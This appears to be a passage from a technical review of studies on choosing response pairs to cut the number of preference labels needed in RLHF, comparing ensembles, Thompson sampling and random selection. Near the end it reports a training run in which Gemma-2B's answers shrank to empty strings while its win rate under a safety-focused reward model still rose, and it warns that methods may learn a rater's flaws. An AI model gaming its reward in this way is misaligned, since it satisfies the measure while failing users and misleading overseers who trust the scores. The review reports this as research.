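Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve passes 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If b were 0.1, ten times as many labels would reduce a loss rate of 30% to about 24%.

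The size of the projected saving depends mainly on the ratio between the two methods' values of b. According to the projection, multiplying the exploring learner's labels by 50, from 20,000 to a million, is worth as much as multiplying the offline learner's by 5,000, from 200,000 to a billion. This requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring learner. If we keep the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels but change the ratio, the result at a million labels is very different:

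| Ratio of the two values of b | Projected saving at a million labels |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | about 1,000-fold |
| 1.5 | about 70-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |

The formula also assumes that every method's win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the win rates of all their methods seemed to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If the exploring learner levelled off before a million labels, its advantage over offline RLHF could shrink or stop growing.

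### Choosing pairs for a fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed to isolate the effect of the choice of response pairs. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the labels affected only the reward model. In the final test, the reward model selected the response it rated highest from 100 new ones, and a simulated rater based on Gemini Pro compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

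They compared passive sampling, Boltzmann exploration, double Thompson sampling and *infomax*, which picks the pair on which the predictions of a ten-member ensemble vary most. Double Thompson sampling performed best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance of passive sampling with 30,000, and its advantage seemed to grow with the number of labels.

The test suited active querying unusually well. To pick the best of 100 responses, a reward model must be accurate about excellent responses, which passive sampling rarely compares with each other. Only one random pair in 10,000 contains two responses from the top 1%. When the language model also learns, its typical responses improve, so random pairs contain more good ones.

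Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information about responses that there was already good reason to reject. Yet Asghari and colleagues later used essentially the same rule in their most successful method. One likely reason is that their language model was learning too, so it gradually stopped writing the bad responses on which infomax can waste labels. Their uncertainty estimates were also better. A variance estimated from ten ensemble members is typically off by almost half, compared with about 14% for a hundred members. A search through the 4,950 pairs that 100 responses form will often pick a pair whose variance has been overestimated.

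The ensemble was much better than an ordinary reward model at predicting several answers together, but only about as good at predicting single answers. Suppose both models predict 50% for a question. The ordinary model treats two answers to that question as separate coin flips, so it gives a 50% chance that they will agree. If half of the ensemble predicts 10% and the other half 90%, the ensemble gives an 82% chance that they will agree.

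One test prompt shows how this can prevent a stall. The rater preferred response A to response B 57.5% of the time, but both the Boltzmann learner and the Thompson sampler at some point ranked B higher. The Thompson sampler's range of plausible predictions still included a preference for A, and after 40,000 labels it ranked the two correctly. The Boltzmann learner did not correct its ranking. Neither learner could query test prompts, so the Thompson sampler must have corrected its mistake through labels on other prompts. The mistake was small, since the rater was nearly indifferent.

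### Choosing pairs while the language model learns

Liu and colleagues measured the saving over a stronger baseline, a language model that trains continually on random pairs of its own latest responses. Their method, SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment), generates twenty responses per prompt, picks one by Thompson sampling, and compares it with the response on which a 20-member ensemble's predictions vary most. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with up to 50,000 labels and Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

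SEA reached the same win rates as the passive learner with between a half and a fifth as many labels. It did better at all three model sizes and with each of three training losses, though its advantage was largest with DPO. If choosing pairs reduced the number of labels by a similar factor for Asghari and colleagues, updating online would account for the remaining factor of two to five. This is a rough guess, because the tasks, models and algorithms differ.

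SEA's saving comes from artificial labels as well as from its choice of pairs. After the first 1,000 samples, about 30% of its policy training uses labels generated by the ensemble, which require no annotation. In tests on the smallest model, choosing pairs helped even without these labels, and adding them helped further. A version with a fixed language model, like the one in the 2024 study, stopped improving once its reward model had settled. Exploration could no longer help because the language model's responses never got better.

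In most of these tests, the rater always preferred the response with the higher score. Liu and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini as a rater, which made the results noisier, but SEA still learned fastest and finished with the highest win rate.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* reports gains with far fewer labels, but in a much smaller experiment. The experiment used a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and measured only how often the reward model predicted a simulated rater's choices. With 1,400 labels, accuracy over three runs averaged 59.7% for the best active version and 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, accuracy was 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. Accuracy for random pairs was slightly lower with more labels, which suggests these results are noisy.

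All five active versions beat random selection at both budgets. With 1,400 labels, the version that chose the second response purely for uncertainty scored 59.6%, and the version that ignored uncertainty when choosing it scored 59.3%. Both used Thompson sampling to choose the first response, so how the first response was chosen may have mattered more than how the second was.

### When random pairs do as well

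Oh and colleagues tested Active Preference Learning (APL) on four newer language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each model first learned from example answers, then trained with online DPO on about 10,000 pairs of its own responses. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and the raters ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and rater. With raters from the GPT-5 family, it was ahead in all six:

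| Task | Rater | Language model | Random pairs | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

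A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the starting model, so in two of these cases the rater detected no benefit from APL's labels.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models already have most of the knowledge they need, so preference training mainly adjusts their style, and almost any pair of responses is enough for that. This may be part of the explanation, but APL's rule is also a weak form of exploration. It first picks the prompts on which the language model's responses are least predictable. Among those, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward, whose preference labels the model predicts most confidently. The rule doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty.

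A confident prediction can be worth testing. In the four-option example, the stalled learner's largest difference in score is between s4 and s2, the comparison that would end the stall. This is luck, because if the learner scored s2 slightly above s1, the largest difference would be between s4 and s1. The rater would nearly always prefer s4, the difference would stay the largest, and the learner would ask about the same pair again. An ensemble would become more certain about that pair with each answer and move on to another.

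Liu and colleagues had already found signs of this weakness. APL saved many labels on their 1-billion-parameter model. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, APL did no better than random selection, but SEA still did better than random. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, APL learned quickly at first and then fell behind random selection. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against APL than against active querying in general.

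*ActiveDPO* (2025) also found that the selection rule matters. On Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, its method consistently produced responses with higher rewards than random selection did. Another active method, APLP, did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2.

### Stability and computing time

APL sometimes prevented a model from collapsing. Oh and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. On the harmlessness task with Gemma-2B and a safety-focused reward model, average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random pairs and rose by 0.1 with APL. The standard deviation for random pairs was 15.9 points over three runs, about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce.

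Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with APL. In one of APL's three cases, random selection caused no drop. APL may make collapse less likely, but so few runs collapsed that the difference could be due to chance.

APL also took 181 seconds for each round of choosing pairs and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify, which is true if APL's choice of pairs brings no benefit. But the extra 172 seconds would cost only about 19 cents at an assumed processor price of $4 an hour, and each round covers a whole batch of labels. If a better selection rule halved the number of labels needed, the savings would easily exceed the computing cost with expert raters, though perhaps not with a cheap AI rater.

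### Why the results disagree

The four main studies differ in the baseline and in how they measure uncertainty, as well as in the number of labels:

| Study | Baseline | Measure of uncertainty | Labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Random pairs from a fixed model | 10-member ensemble | Up to about 40,000 | About tenfold |
| Liu and colleagues | Random pairs from a model that keeps learning | 20-member ensemble | Up to 50,000 | Two- to fivefold |
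| Asghari and colleagues | Offline RLHF | 100-member ensemble | Up to 200,000 | More than tenfold |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs from a model that keeps learning | None, only the model's own probabilities and scores | About 10,000 | No consistent saving |

Exploration saves the most labels when the alternative is a learner that collects labels on responses that never improve. Compared with a model that keeps learning, the best estimate is that exploration reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, and only with an ensemble. A company that already collects labels on its latest model's responses should therefore not expect to save 90% of those labels by choosing which pairs to compare.

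The studies may disagree partly because they measure success differently. Three measure how many labels each method needs to reach a given win rate, while Oh and colleagues compare win rates after a fixed number of labels. When win rate improves slowly with extra labels, a large saving in labels can correspond to a small difference in win rate. In the earlier example with b = 0.1, a tenfold saving would be a difference of only six percentage points, which is easy to miss with three runs per method. But the difference in measures cannot explain why APL did worse than random selection with every GPT-5 rater.

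The number of labels probably matters too. In the 2024 study, the advantage of double Thompson sampling grew as labels accumulated, so a test with 10,000 labels may be too small to show much of that advantage.

The variety of the candidate responses also limits how many labels exploration can save. If the candidates are all similar, the choice of pair makes little difference. Suppose the language model writes a useful response once in 100 tries. A random pair includes it 2% of the time, a set of sixteen candidates 15% of the time, and a set of 100 candidates 63% of the time. Even a perfect rule for choosing pairs can therefore show raters a rare response at most eight times as often as random selection would with sixteen candidates, and at most 50 times as often with 100.

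All four studies used models as raters, and mostly measured success by the preferences of the same model that supplied the labels. A method that needs fewer labels to reach a high win rate may therefore only be learning the rater's flaws faster. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B trained on labels from the safety-focused reward model, and its answers grew shorter until all sixteen sampled answers were empty. Its win rate still rose from 50% to more than 70%, perhaps because an empty answer cannot be harmful.

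The saving could also be smaller with human raters. Asghari and colleagues simulated a rater with fixed preferences. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, active selection lost most of its advantage when the rater's priorities changed from question to question.
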